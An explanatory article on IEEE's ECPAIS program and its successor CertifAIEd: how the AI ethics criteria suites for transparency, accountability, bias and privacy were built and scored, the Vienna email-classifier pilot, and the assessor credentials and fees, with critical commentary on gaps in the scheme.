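# The IEEE Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) and IEEE CertifAIEd

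## Why IEEE started the program in 2018, and who took part

IEEE, an international association of engineers, announced the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) on 1 October 2018 to write criteria for certifying that an AI system meets ethical requirements. "Autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS, is IEEE's term for AI systems and other software or machines that decide or act with some independence. By December 2019 the program's experts had finished three sets of criteria, called suites, one each for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias (systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes). IEEE later added a suite for privacy and turned the work into a certification program, IEEE CertifAIEd, which awarded its first mark to a Vienna email-sorting system in November 2021. CertifAIEd still takes applications, and according to IEEE SA's *IEEE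 CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, its design draws on input since 2018 from people and organisations around the world.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries, publishes journals and holds some 1,900 conferences a year. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), wrote the Wi-Fi standard. In *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, Hessami (2024) counted more than 1,500 IEEE SA standards and projects, 380 corporate members and 7,500 individual members. Ali Hessami, an engineer who runs the British firm Vega Systems, was vice chair of ECPAIS and designed its working method.

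Traditional standards of this kind deal with whether devices are safe and work together. Ethics was a new subject for them, and some engineers did not want it included. In Emerj's interview-based article *Establishing AI Ethics*, Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE SA, recalled critics who said that ethics was a matter for politicians, not engineers.

### Standards, criteria, certificates and marks

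A standard is a document that sets out requirements or recommended practice. A consensus standard is one that the interested parties have agreed on through an open procedure. Showing that a given product follows a published standard takes a separate step, called conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes this in *Conformity assessment* as demonstrating that a product, service, process, system or person meets the relevant requirements. Those requirements can come from a standard, a law, a contract or the rules of a particular program.

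ECPAIS wrote its own certification criteria, each stating something that an applicant has to show. IEEE SA developed them outside its ordinary procedure for standards. An applicant who satisfies the criteria receives a certificate, which is an independent body's written assurance that the product meets the specified requirements, and may then display a label called a mark. ISO (2003) defined a third-party mark as a protected one, meaning that it is legally protected against unauthorised use. A certificate can list the requirements that the assessors applied, but someone who sees only the mark learns that the product passed and has to look elsewhere for the requirements.

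Different parties can do the checking. *Learn the Basics*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the maker of a product the first party, its buyer the second, and an independent body with no interest in the sale the third. Strictly speaking, only third parties can certify a product. Governments have a separate role where regulations apply. *Conformity Assessment* (2024), from DKE, the German organisation for electrical standards, ranks a maker's own declaration lowest for safety because customers have only the maker's information to go on, but the declaration is also the quickest way to market.

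IEEE wanted third-party certification. Hessami told Emerj that self-certification "could be a risk" and that an independent party would have more credibility. He added that ECPAIS was not itself a certification body. It would write the criteria, and in Karachalios's account outside organisations would check the systems and issue the certificates. This split makes sense because a body that both writes the requirements and grants the certificates has some incentive to keep the requirements easy to pass. ISO keeps the two roles strictly separate and certifies nobody. IEEE SA did not manage this at first. *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, which it published, describes how a panel of IEEE's own experts made the assessment in the Vienna case.

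### Ethically Aligned Design and the P7000 standards

ECPAIS grew out of a volunteer network that IEEE SA started in April 2016, now called the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. By 2026 the network had brought together over 700 experts, according to IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*. In the IEEE Standards University article *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, Karachalios describes the network's two tasks as writing a guidance document called *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposing new standards projects.

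More than 100 people wrote the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which contained over 80 issues with a recommendation for each. IEEE invited comments on it until 6 March 2017 and later released a second draft. The two drafts drew 500 pages of feedback before the finished "First Edition" came out on 25 March 2019, according to CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, some of whose researchers contributed.) Meeri Haataja, who chaired ECPAIS, credits the document with inspiring the program. She must be referring to the drafts, since the program launched nearly six months before the First Edition appeared.

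The standards projects became the P7000 series, in which P marks a standard still in draft. P7000 itself sets out a process for handling ethical concerns while engineers design a system. P7001 covers transparency, P7002 data privacy and P7003 algorithmic bias. By March 2019 the series had grown to fourteen projects, including ones on employers' handling of data and the trustworthiness of news sources, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019).

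So IEEE already had projects under way on two of the three themes that ECPAIS took up. It described the program as a complement to the series, and it probably wanted a separate set of criteria largely for speed. The transparency standard appeared in 2021 and the privacy standard in 2022. P7003, the standard on algorithmic bias, took seven years and came out only in January 2025, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* A certification program that waited for it would have had no IEEE standard on bias to certify against until then. ECPAIS finished its suite on algorithmic bias, along with the other two, in little more than a year. *IEEE Use Case* (David, Goldenstein and colleagues, 2020), which Hessami co-wrote for the program, says that the ECPAIS method gives finished results in months, while standards work takes years.

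The March 2019 slides also list "pathways for emerging IEEE standards" among the uses of ECPAIS's process model, so IEEE SA already expected that the quick criteria might feed back into the slower standards.

### The launch and the founding members

IEEE started the program to write specifications for certification and marking that would advance transparency and accountability and reduce algorithmic bias (IEEE, 2018). Karachalios said the program was needed because consumers and citizens increasingly expect technology to conform to ethical principles as well as to work. The announcement came shortly before a European ministerial conference on AI in Helsinki, where IEEE was to join a roundtable on algorithmic transparency.

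Haataja made a fuller argument in *How certification promotes responsible innovation in the algorithmic age* (2020). She argued that organisations had hardly any credible way to show customers, or even their own staff, that their AI deserved trust, and that distrust might hold back useful technology in fields such as medicine and agriculture. A mark from a recognised, independent body would reward organisations that had done careful work and put market pressure on those that had not. The argument is as much commercial as moral, and it holds only if buyers come to know and care about the mark and careless firms cannot easily get it. Haataja wrote that industry had voiced an "urgent need" for such marks but cited no survey or market data.

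IEEE was also unclear at first about what it would certify. In the launch announcement, it described marks for "certified A/IS products, systems and services". On the program's own web page, IEEE SA offered certification for "the processes around" those products, but also said that people needed to see at a glance whether a system was "safe" or "trusted". A company can document its procedures and supervise its staff well and still release a system that makes unfair decisions, so a certificate for the process supports a weaker conclusion than a certificate for the product. By November 2021 IEEE had settled on the stronger wording. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) presents the mark as recognition that a product, service or system meets the criteria.

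IEEE named eight founding members. Five were companies:

- Saidot.ai, a Finnish start-up that makes software for governing AI
- Accenture, the consultancy
- Combient, a Nordic network of large companies
- Vega Systems, Hessami's firm
- VERSES, an American technology start-up

The other three were public bodies: the City of Vienna, Finland's Ministry of Finance and the City of Espoo, which borders Helsinki. A copy of the announcement in the trade publication ITOps Times (2018) includes a ninth name, H5, an American legal technology firm. The version IEEE sent over Business Wire omits H5.

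Finnish organisations and firms that advise on AI or sell tools for managing it are heavily represented on the list. It includes none of the large AI developers of the time, such as Google, Microsoft or IBM, and no consumer organisation, civil rights group, trade union or university. The founding group therefore lacked the companies whose systems a widely used mark would have to cover, and it had no member whose main job is to speak for people affected by automated decisions. The public bodies could partly represent those people, but they were also prospective users of AI and of the certificates. Karachalios described Finland's government, Vienna and New York City to Emerj as the program's "first customers–more like partners", although New York is not listed among the founders.

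Others could join later. IEEE SA called the program "global, open and inclusive" and welcomed individuals as well as organisations, from fields including engineering, law, philosophy and health. But taking part required corporate membership of IEEE SA, and newcomers had to complete the membership process by 31 March 2019 to keep their right to participate. This requirement would have been much harder for a small charity or an academic working alone to meet than for a consultancy.

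Haataja was connected to the project in several ways. She was an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose profile *Meeri Haataja* confirms that she was chief executive and co-founder of Saidot and had earlier worked for Accenture. She also chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI program, which delivered its final report in March 2019, and in that role she persuaded more than 70 organisations to commit to the ethical use of AI. Her interest dated from her time at OP Financial Group, a customer-owned Finnish bank, where she had wondered how to convince customers that the bank always used their data for their benefit, as she recounted in thisisFINLAND's *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric*. As an example of a use that called for standards and certificates, she cited recruitment software that rates applicants by tiny facial movements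 and might discriminate.

Both the chair and the vice chair therefore ran founding member companies, and AI certification would tend to raise demand for Saidot's products. Such ties are common in standards work, because the people who know a field usually earn their living in it. The ties don't show that anyone skewed the criteria, but they make the absence of consumer and civil society groups a greater weakness, since those groups would have been the natural check on commercial interests.

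Finland's government also had a practical use in mind. Its Ministry of Finance was studying AuroraAI, a planned network linking public and private services around events in people's lives, such as moving away to study. Karachalios told Emerj that the Finns wanted every algorithmic system to have an identity, a description and a certificate, and were working with ECPAIS to achieve this.

### Phase I and Phase II

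The program's executive committee planned to meet for the first time in fall 2018 and to start on the criteria in 2019. David and colleagues date the start of ECPAIS to November 2018, a month after the announcement, probably because the work itself began then. They date the completion of the three suites, which ended Phase I, to December 2019.

IEEE announced the result on 26 February 2020, a week after the European Commission published a white paper that called for high-risk AI to undergo conformity assessment before release. IEEE intended the suites for cities and for public and private organisations in fields such as health care, finance, car making and services for the elderly. It said it would share the criteria with those who joined Phase II. Outsiders could learn the three themes from the announcement, but they could not judge from it how demanding the requirements were.

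In Phase II, IEEE invited organisations to lead efforts to apply one of the suites of criteria in their own industries, develop a proof of concept, or help work out how assessors should apply the criteria in practice. In the announcement, Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's city-owned utility group, called the results of the first phase "very promising". Wiener Stadtwerke later supplied the pilot case.

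In the same announcement, IEEE promised a service for fall 2020, which it expected to include consultation and a quality mark for organisations that wanted to demonstrate their "due diligence". Offering both is hard to reconcile with third-party certification, since an assessor who has advised a client on how to pass is not fully independent of the result. IEEE announced the first CertifAIEd mark on 15 November 2021, about a year later than planned. That announcement did not include a reason for the delay.

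Part of the explanation may be that much was still missing in early 2020. The three suites had taken about thirteen months to write, and the first mark came twenty-three months after they were finished. From a list of criteria alone, an assessor cannot work out which ones apply to a given system, what counts as evidence or who is competent to judge it. Hessami lists the tools that the program developed to fill those gaps: a method for profiling a system's ethical risks, a register of ethical issues, a format for the applicant's evidence, an assessment report and competence rules for assessors. The Vienna pilot, finished in 2021, was the first trial of the whole procedure on a real system.

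## What the criteria require and how they are scored

IEEE published the top level of each criteria suite in 2022, in four PDFs of 21 to 25 pages that it calls ontological specifications. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone share them for non-commercial purposes but not alter them. Each contains a definition of the ethical quality, a diagram of the factors that help or hinder it, and a table of requirements with the evidence and scoring for each.

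### How the expert groups built the suites

A separate group of volunteers wrote each suite. Nell Watson chaired the transparency group, with Jonathan Barr as vice chair. Ozlem Ulgen chaired the accountability group, Ansgar Koene the algorithmic bias group and Patricia Shaw the privacy group. Hessami was technical editor of all four documents and a member of every group. IEEE lists 17 people for transparency but only five for privacy. The volunteers' backgrounds included law, computer science and auditing.

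The groups began with "ideas capture" workshops, where they collected factors that might strengthen or weaken the quality in question. They diagrammed the helpful factors as drivers and the harmful ones as inhibitors. They then turned each factor into a goal, and for each goal they wrote one or more ethical foundational requirements (EFRs) and a list of acceptable evidence.

IEEE says the bias, accountability and privacy groups each held 16 workshops, but gives no figure for the transparency group. The repeated figure may be a copying error, because the bias and privacy documents both describe their diagrams as showing influences on "ethical accountability". The bias group could also draw on two trial assessments, one of a system that sorts customer emails and the other of a tool that detects sentiment in text. Its bibliography lists draft reports on both from September 2019.

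IEEE included inhibitors because shortages of staff, poor management or technical limits can prevent people from acting on good intentions. This was sensible, because a group that lists only desirable qualities will probably write down "be open with users" but may not consider what a company's lawyers will do when openness creates legal risk. The method's weakness is that the result depends heavily on who takes part, and five people is a small group to decide what privacy requires.

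### The four suites

Every suite includes three drivers, with small changes of wording: good governance in the organisation, a clear account of how the system operates, and continued attention to the ethical quality over the system's life. The suites differ mostly in their other factors.

| Suite | Drivers | Inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Governance; clarity of operations; awareness of AIS interaction; confidence in system behaviour; accessible control and feedback; upholding ethical integrity | Behavioural obfuscation; concern with liability; protection of trade secrets |
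| Accountability | Governance; clarity of operations; human oversight; user interactions; upholding the ethical profile | Random and systematic errors; rubber stamping; inadequate or missing records |
| Algorithmic bias | Governance; clarity of operations; context alignment; justified use of protected characteristics; monitoring of system behaviour; maintaining the bias profile | Lack of process transparency |
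| Privacy | Governance; clarity of operations; ethical design and development; human oversight; user awareness and empowerment; maintaining privacy integrity; decommissioning | Overreaching and overfitting; authoritarian and compulsory pressures; accidental exposure; malicious exposure; systemic vulnerability |

**Transparency.** IEEE defines ethical transparency as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" and the satisfaction of certain expectations, such as the preservation of autonomy and self-determination. Its definition of ethical privacy is identical except that "privacy" replaces "transparency", so neither explains much. Readers have to learn what IEEE means from the drivers and inhibitors.

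The inhibitors are the more distinctive part. Under "protection of trade secrets", an organisation may not use intellectual property as a reason to minimise or avoid transparency. It must document its compromises and show that it prioritised transparency. Under "concern with liability", its lawyers must commit in advance to putting transparency first. "Behavioural obfuscation" covers attempts to deceive people and the concealment of side effects on third parties, such as pollution. Many companies would find these rules hard to accept if an assessor applied them strictly.

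The table contains at least one clear drafting error. Under liability, IEEE lists the "presence" of transparency-related legal cases as a mandatory requirement, but asks for the absence of such cases as evidence. Read literally, no product could satisfy both. IEEE presumably meant applicants to disclose any cases.

IEEE defines **accountability** as taking responsibility for actions, omissions and outcomes, and for ethical consequences such as justice and redress. Responsibility stays with people and organisations, since IEEE considers it premature to assign any to the systems. Under the human oversight goal, the amount of review required depends on the product. A chip in a fire alarm needs review at design and manufacture, whereas a healthcare robot or a system that makes hiring decisions needs human review throughout its life.

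IEEE uses "rubber stamping" to mean making a minimal effort that follows the letter of a requirement but not its spirit. To avoid it, an organisation needs an ethics policy that it can implement, measure and communicate publicly, and its board has to consider ethics regularly. The evidence includes board minutes, annual reports, a named person in charge, and questionnaires completed by business partners and other outsiders. A company making only a minimal effort could produce nearly all of this. The questionnaires are probably the best check because the company does not write the answers, although it may well choose who answers them.

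**Algorithmic bias.** IEEE defines algorithmic bias as automated recommendations or predictions that disproportionately favour one party over another. This is more neutral than the everyday meaning, because such bias can be good or bad. For example, a system might deliberately give extra weight to a group to correct an existing unfairness. IEEE also concedes that nobody can remove bias completely, since every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The suite therefore requires organisations to set limits on harmful bias and keep within them.

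One driver covers the justified use of protected characteristics. The law generally prohibits discrimination on these grounds, but a medical system may need to treat men and women differently. A developer may also need the information to prevent indirect discrimination. For example, a lender that never records applicants' sex will find it hard to discover that its model is rejecting women because of a correlated factor, such as part-time work. An organisation that uses protected characteristics has to list them, justify each use, show that it explored alternatives and explain what would happen without the characteristics.

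The context alignment driver requires organisations to test and tune a system again in each new setting before moving it there. This addresses a common failure, since a model that is fair to different groups in one country may be unfair in another with a different population.

The **privacy** suite is the broadest of the four, and IEEE intends it to go beyond data protection law and cover people's dignity and inner life. Organisations must counter "overreaching", which includes drawing unreasonable inferences from isolated data points. To do this, they must keep people informed about what their systems can infer, and do ongoing market research to find out whether people have understood.

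Privacy is also the only suite with a decommissioning goal, under which the operator must delete all of the system's inputs and outputs. This is awkward to combine with the transparency suite, which requires organisations to log the system's behaviour for every input and send the logs to a central server for audit. A product that had to meet both suites would need a rule for how long to keep the logs, and the specifications do not include one.

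The goal "Authoritarian and compulsory pressures" concerns governments that demand access to a system or its data. Its strictest requirement applies to vendors selling to a regime whose conduct would conflict with the expectations of the people who supplied the training data. The vendor must provide a new system trained on data whose use those people have approved. Retraining could be very expensive, yet the only evidence listed for this goal is the organisation's posted policy documents.

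### The parts of a requirement

IEEE classes each requirement as either normative (mandatory) or instructive (recommended). All but two are normative. The two instructive requirements are in the transparency suite and concern simulating and modelling how the system will operate.

Each requirement also has one or more duty holders, the parties that must meet it:

- The developer designs and builds a component or system.
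- The integrator combines components, perhaps from several developers, and tests and installs the whole.
- The operator runs the system to provide a service.
- The maintainer monitors, services and upgrades it.
- The regulator enforces standards and laws.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. End users count as stakeholders but have no duties. An integrator may rely on certificates or other proof from its suppliers, which should help with products assembled from other companies' models.

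In the transparency suite, IEEE assigns all 28 requirements to all five duty holders, so the duty-holder column is nearly useless for dividing up the work. Some of the assignments are also odd. For example, a regulator can require a company to offer an opt-out but can't build one into the company's product. IEEE is more careful in the bias suite, where it assigns regulators only the governance requirements.

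The next column gives an impact level, which is low, medium or high. Low-impact systems have to meet the fewest requirements, and medium-impact systems have to meet more. High-impact systems, which are likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare, have to meet all of them. Ethics profiling, the risk assessment at the start of the process, determines the level and, according to IEEE, also which of the four suites apply.

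After the list of required evidence comes the measurement, which usually has two tiers. The assessor first decides whether there are any critical findings or areas that need attention. The assessor then gives a score:

- 5: excels baseline requirements
- 4: sustains baseline requirements
- 3: meets baseline requirements
- 2: needs improvement
- 1: does not meet requirements

A score of 3 is usually enough to pass, but elements with a particularly strong risk may need a higher score. IEEE allows other scales where they suit the evidence better. In the bias suite, for example, the scale for context alignment runs from 0 (nonconformance) to 2 (conformance).

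The public tables give one score per goal, "based on aggregate of satisfying sublevel goals", but no formula for the aggregation. IEEE also does not explain what separates a product that "meets" the baseline from one that "sustains" it, or whether a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. Two competent assessors could therefore easily give the same product different scores. In the report *AI Watch*, European Commission researchers Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) thought the criteria could in future provide a basis for verifying compliance with the EU's AI law. Consistent scoring would matter much more for that use than for a voluntary mark.

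### An example: a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions and decides on small refund claims. It writes fluently enough that customers might take it for a member of staff, so the transparency goal "awareness of AIS interaction" applies. IEEE sets three requirements under this goal, all of them normative and low-impact:

1. Users know what kind of product they are dealing with, including whether it contains an AI element.
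2. Users can opt out.
3. Users can challenge a decision by the system "effectively and efficiently".

IEEE lists five items of evidence that the shop has to provide: reasonable information about the chatbot, a specific means of giving users that information before use, a way for them to acknowledge it, an opt-out, and a way to challenge decisions. The shop might submit screenshots of a pop-up that identifies the chatbot as automated and has a button to continue. For the opt-out, it might show a "speak to a person" button and the rota of staff who handle those requests. For challenges, it might show an appeal form and its procedure for reviewing refused refunds.

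If all of this works, the assessor would have no critical findings and would probably give a 3. If there were no way to reach a person, the shop would fail a mandatory requirement and could expect a 1 or a 2. Cases in between are harder to score, such as when staff are available only on weekday mornings or appeals take three weeks. The assessor would have to decide whether that was "efficient", since IEEE sets no time limit.

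The goal is for users to know they are talking to a machine, but the evidence shows only that the shop told them. IEEE gives terms and conditions as an example of how to inform users beforehand, and few customers read those. A short survey asking customers whether they had been talking to a person would test the goal directly. It is not among the five items, though the shop could submit one and an assessor might give it a 4.

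### What the impact levels mean for a low-risk system

The suites use the impact levels differently. In the transparency table, all 28 requirements have a low-impact tag (one has "L" instead of "LI", surely a misprint). In the bias and accountability tables, every tag is high-impact. Only the privacy table mixes levels. Its goals on maintaining privacy integrity, overreaching and authoritarian pressures are low-impact, governance and decommissioning are among its medium-impact goals, and most of its requirements on malicious exposure are high-impact.

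Each tag seems to mark the lowest risk level at which a requirement applies. If so, a low-risk system would have to meet all the public transparency requirements, just as a high-risk system would, but none of the public requirements on bias or accountability.

IEEE evidently did not work this way in the Vienna pilot. Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022) report in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* that its panel rated the system low-risk and still applied 43 accountability criteria. The pilot came before the 2022 documents, so IEEE may have changed the tags since. But I doubt that separate groups independently concluded that every transparency requirement is basic and every accountability requirement is advanced. They more likely filled in the column on different assumptions, and the real grading probably happens during profiling or in the unpublished criteria. Either way, a company can't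 work out from the public tables which requirements its product would face.

### Documents and measurements

Most of the evidence consists of documents: organisation charts, policies, manuals, design specifications and logs. IEEE tells developers they can also submit screenshots, meeting slides and strategy papers. Documents are good evidence on some matters, such as who is responsible when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence of how a system treats people.

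IEEE asks for measured performance in several places. Under transparency, applicants must report the accuracy of both the system and its AI components. Under accountability, organisations must measure how many incidents have occurred, how well they dealt with them and how fast they can carry out an emergency stop. IEEE asks for the most in the bias suite: test results against a performance threshold, tests on local data, successful tests against benchmarks, and records of performance before and after any correction.

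The bias table does not name a metric or set a threshold, so the organisation defines its own acceptable performance and justifies its own limits on bias. An article on IEEE's website by Usha Jagannathan, who works on AI products at IEEE SA, lists some common metrics. Demographic parity compares how often different groups receive a favourable outcome, and equalized odds compares the system's true and false positive rates across groups.

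The choice of fairness metric can decide the result. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay it. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other, failing demographic parity. An applicant for the mark could report whichever metric made its model look better, and the main safeguard is an assessor who asks why it chose that metric. Jagannathan recommends using several metrics together, which would make this harder, but the public criteria do not require it.

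There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical thresholds out of the criteria, because the suites are supposed to cover everything from thermostats to medical systems and no single threshold would suit them all. IEEE plans to tailor the general criteria to particular sectors. Without thresholds, though, a buyer can learn little from the mark alone about how accurate or fair a product is.

### Unpublished criteria and ageing documents

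The specifications contain only Level 1 of the criteria. The transparency and bias suites have three levels, and the accountability and privacy suites have two. The unpublished levels probably contain much of the technical detail. Neppel and colleagues name six of the accountability criteria from Vienna, including error analysis and hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control how a model learns). None of the six is in the public accountability table. The full suites may therefore be less vague than the public criteria described above. Outsiders can't check this, and people affected by a certified system can't look up all the criteria it had to satisfy.

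Each specification also carries a notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and not a consensus document. IEEE supplies the text "as is" and does not guarantee that it is accurate or complete. Much of this is routine legal caution, but the point about consensus matters because IEEE SA wrote the criteria outside its usual procedure for standards.

IEEE warns that a certification will become "progressively less effective" unless periodic updates to the criteria keep up with changes in technology, law, culture and public expectations. The groups tried to anticipate changes by discussing technologies that existed only as prototypes, but IEEE still calls regular amendments important.

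There is no sign that IEEE has revised the 2022 editions. Its main page for the program lists the same four themes and mentions an update to the certification for professionals, but not to the criteria. IEEE SA's product certification page does not mention a new edition either. IEEE could have changed the unpublished levels without announcing it.

The public text fits some current products poorly. None of the four specifications mentions large language models, the technology behind most new chatbots. Under "confidence in system behaviour", a system must operate consistently and predictably in various environments. If the shop's chatbot ran on a language model, it might word its answer differently each time a customer asked the same question, and occasionally give a different answer altogether. An assessor would have to decide, without guidance from the 2022 text, how much variation still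 counts as consistent.

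## The Vienna pilot and the CertifAIEd certification program, 2021 to 2026

The first system to go through the whole procedure was an email classifier, which was much simpler than a chatbot. Wien Energie, an energy supplier in the Wiener Stadtwerke group, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. An employee used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories so that it reached the right team. This took less than 30 seconds per email but filled one person's whole working day. Wiener Stadtwerke began developing the classifier in 2019 to take over the job. It had very good training data, with several hundred thousand emails that staff had sorted by hand over the years.

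The system only sorts the emails, and a member of staff still reads each one, decides what to do about it and writes the reply. If the system picks the wrong category, the request goes to the wrong team and the customer probably waits longer.

### The pilot step by step

Most of the public information about the pilot comes from Dietmar Schabus, who developed the system. IEEE SA published his account shortly before it announced the mark. Wiener Stadtwerke began by explaining the system, including its architecture, training data and effects on staff, to a panel of five IEEE experts.

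The panel then did the ethics profiling. It considered concrete scenarios for the system's use at Wiener Stadtwerke and rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. Risk assessments normally also weigh how serious a harm would be, but Schabus mentions only likelihood.

On this basis, the panel judged the system low-risk overall and chose accountability as the most relevant of the four suites. Because of the low risk rating, Wiener Stadtwerke had to address only part of that suite, and IEEE SA sent the company a list of 43 criteria with brief definitions.

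Wiener Stadtwerke's main task was collecting the evidence, which Neppel and colleagues labelled "Einiges an Arbeit" (roughly "quite a bit of work") in their slides. The company gathered technical documentation, software details, meeting minutes, role definitions and data analysis results. It used a template from IEEE SA to compile these into a Case for Ethics, the document in which an applicant sets out its evidence for each criterion. The finished document was 150 pages long, or about three and a half pages per criterion.

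A Case for Ethics contains both an argument and the evidence for it. In its case, Wiener Stadtwerke claimed that the system and its use were "ethically unproblematic" and tried to support that claim. Preparing the case is useful because it makes the applicant think through every criterion, but the applicant has little reason to look for evidence against itself, so the assessors have to find the gaps.

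The panel replied with an assessment report on how far the company had met each of the 43 criteria and what it could improve on each. The panel concluded that the system deserved certification. Schabus writes that the feedback contained many useful pointers, but he does not say what they were or give any of the scores.

### How much the Vienna mark covers

IEEE SA announced the mark on 15 November 2021 and described Vienna as the first city in the world to earn it. IEEE had examined one low-risk tool, the email system at a subsidiary of a city-owned company, and the panel had applied only the accountability suite. The announcement did not mention the email system or the use of a single suite, so readers could easily have concluded that IEEE had examined the city's use of AI in general.

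The announcement is also misleading about privacy. It quotes Deputy Director General Peter Weinelt as saying that data security and data protection had to come first and that this was why "we" had the program certified. But the panel did not apply the privacy suite. Emails to an energy supplier contain names and addresses, and some probably describe trouble paying a bill. The panel may have considered this during profiling, and Wiener Stadtwerke has to comply with data protection law in any case. Even so, the mark is weak evidence of data security or data protection. IEEE SA later used Weinelt's remark as the case study in a sales article, *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*.

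The panel did not apply the bias suite either. The system might misroute emails from customers who write in imperfect German more often than emails from other customers, making them wait longer for an answer. To check, Wiener Stadtwerke would have to compare error rates for different groups of customers. ECPAIS's bias group used a trial assessment of an email-sorting system in 2019, possibly this one, but Schabus does not report any such comparison.

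Both sides had reasons to want the system to pass. IEEE needed a successful first case, and the applicant belonged to a founding member of ECPAIS. Schabus calls the framework "excellent" and believes it is strict enough to protect the people affected, but he built the system that had just passed. An email sorter whose every output goes to a human reader should pass a reasonable ethics assessment, so the panel was not necessarily lenient.

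For that reason, though, the pilot was not a hard test of the procedure. It showed that a company could assemble the evidence and that assessors could work through it, but not whether the assessors would have caught a harmful system, especially since Schabus does not describe them testing the software themselves or speaking to customers. A better test would be to give assessors a system with known faults and see how many they find.

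Outsiders cannot check the panel's reasoning, because neither the Case for Ethics nor the assessment report seems to be public. In a comment on Schabus's article, a reader considering the framework asked for the full report, or at least the 26 values and 43 criteria, but nobody has posted a reply.

### How product certification works in 2026

IEEE SA now divides product certification into four phases, which a flyer, IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification*, describes in more detail:

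1. Enquiry: an Authorized Assessor and the company agree on what to assess, the timetable, the budget and who will take part.
2. Ethics profiling: they work out together which values the product affects and how strongly.
3. Assessment: the company collects evidence for each criterion, the assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence, and the company submits its Case for Ethics.
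4. Certification and mark: an Authorized Certifier reviews the Case for Ethics, writes the assessment report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the company to a registry.

The main improvement since the Vienna pilot is that a separate certifier now makes the final decision. In the pilot, one panel rated the risk, chose the suite and judged the evidence. The separation helps because, under the current rules, the assessor works closely with the company for months and could easily come to want it to succeed.

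The profiling phase is still vulnerable because the applicant helps set the rating that decides how many criteria it must meet. According to the flyer, "both parties agree" on the values affected and their relative impact. A company that persuades its assessor to rate its hiring software medium-risk instead of high-risk saves a lot of work. The certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and "related material", which presumably includes the profile, but the flyer does not say whether the certifier can reject the profile and make the company start again.

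Assessors can also sell advice. In a leaflet for prospective assessors, IEEE lists helping organisations to meet the CertifAIEd criteria among their services, "independent of an IEEE CertifAIEd assessment". This is fine if one assessor advises a company and another assesses it, but the leaflet has no rule against one assessor doing both for the same client.

IEEE invites consultancies, test laboratories, certification bodies and regulators to join as assessment collaborators. Two known collaborators are TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company, and LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group LG. The collaborators assess products, but IEEE SA still issues the product certificates, which its managing director, Alpesh Shah, signs. In 2018 IEEE SA had planned to leave both assessment and certification to outside bodies.

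### Assessors and certified professionals

IEEE also certifies people. Its professional certification is open to anyone with at least one year's experience of using AI at work, and IEEE aims it at lawyers, insurance underwriters, quality managers and policymakers as well as developers. Applicants have their work experience verified, take a course and pass an exam. IEEE estimates that this process typically takes three months in Europe. The certification lasts three years, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification*.

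A year of using AI is a low bar for someone who might later have to judge whether a developer chose a suitable fairness metric. But the professional certification alone does not allow holders to assess products; for that, they must take a further Master Level Assessor course. IEEE made a similar distinction earlier, when trainees took a course and an exam and then applied for authorisation. IEEE SA's *Certificate of Completion* for that course states that the training alone does not authorise the holder to assess or certify. Lead Assessors received a separate *Certificate of Recognition* from IEEE SA, which was valid for two years and covered both profiling and assessment.

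TÜV SÜD's AI experts were the first Lead Assessors. By November 2024 there were 167 Authorized Assessors in 28 countries, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. In July 2026, IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 305 names, nearly half of them Lead Assessors. The list includes several people who wrote the criteria, among them Ali Hessami, Nell Watson and Patricia Shaw.

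A separate registry of certified professionals had about 240 names in November 2026. Many people are on both lists, so adding the two would overstate the total. The lists also show different qualifications for some people. Hessami, for example, is a Lead Assessor on one but has no assessor qualification on the other. IEEE SA was moving people from the old credentials to an updated program, which probably explains the mismatch, but a company looking for a qualified assessor would have to ask which list is right.

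IEEE SA also licenses its curriculum to other institutions. MBRSG, a government school in Dubai, included it in a five-day course for AI ethics assessors in May 2025 (MBRSG, 2025). IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) promotes certification of AI products for children.

### Fees and the "assessed" label

IEEE SA gives no list price for full product certification, stating only that cost and duration depend on size and scope. By 2026 it had also introduced a cheaper option, described in IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. A licensed Lead Assessor carries out a "basic review" of a product using the CertifAIEd criteria and submits it to a registry. The product can then be promoted with the logo "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd".

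| What is on offer | Who pays | Published fee |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certificate and exam | The individual | $499 for IEEE members, $649 for others |
| Self-study course for the exam | The individual | $699 for members, $799 for others |
| Repeat exam | The individual | $299 |
| Licence to carry out basic assessments | The Lead Assessor | $999 a year |
| Registry listing for an assessed product | The company | $499 a year |
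| Upgrade from a listing to full certification | The company | $2,999 once, less the listing fee |
| Full certification without a prior listing | The company | Depends on size and scope |

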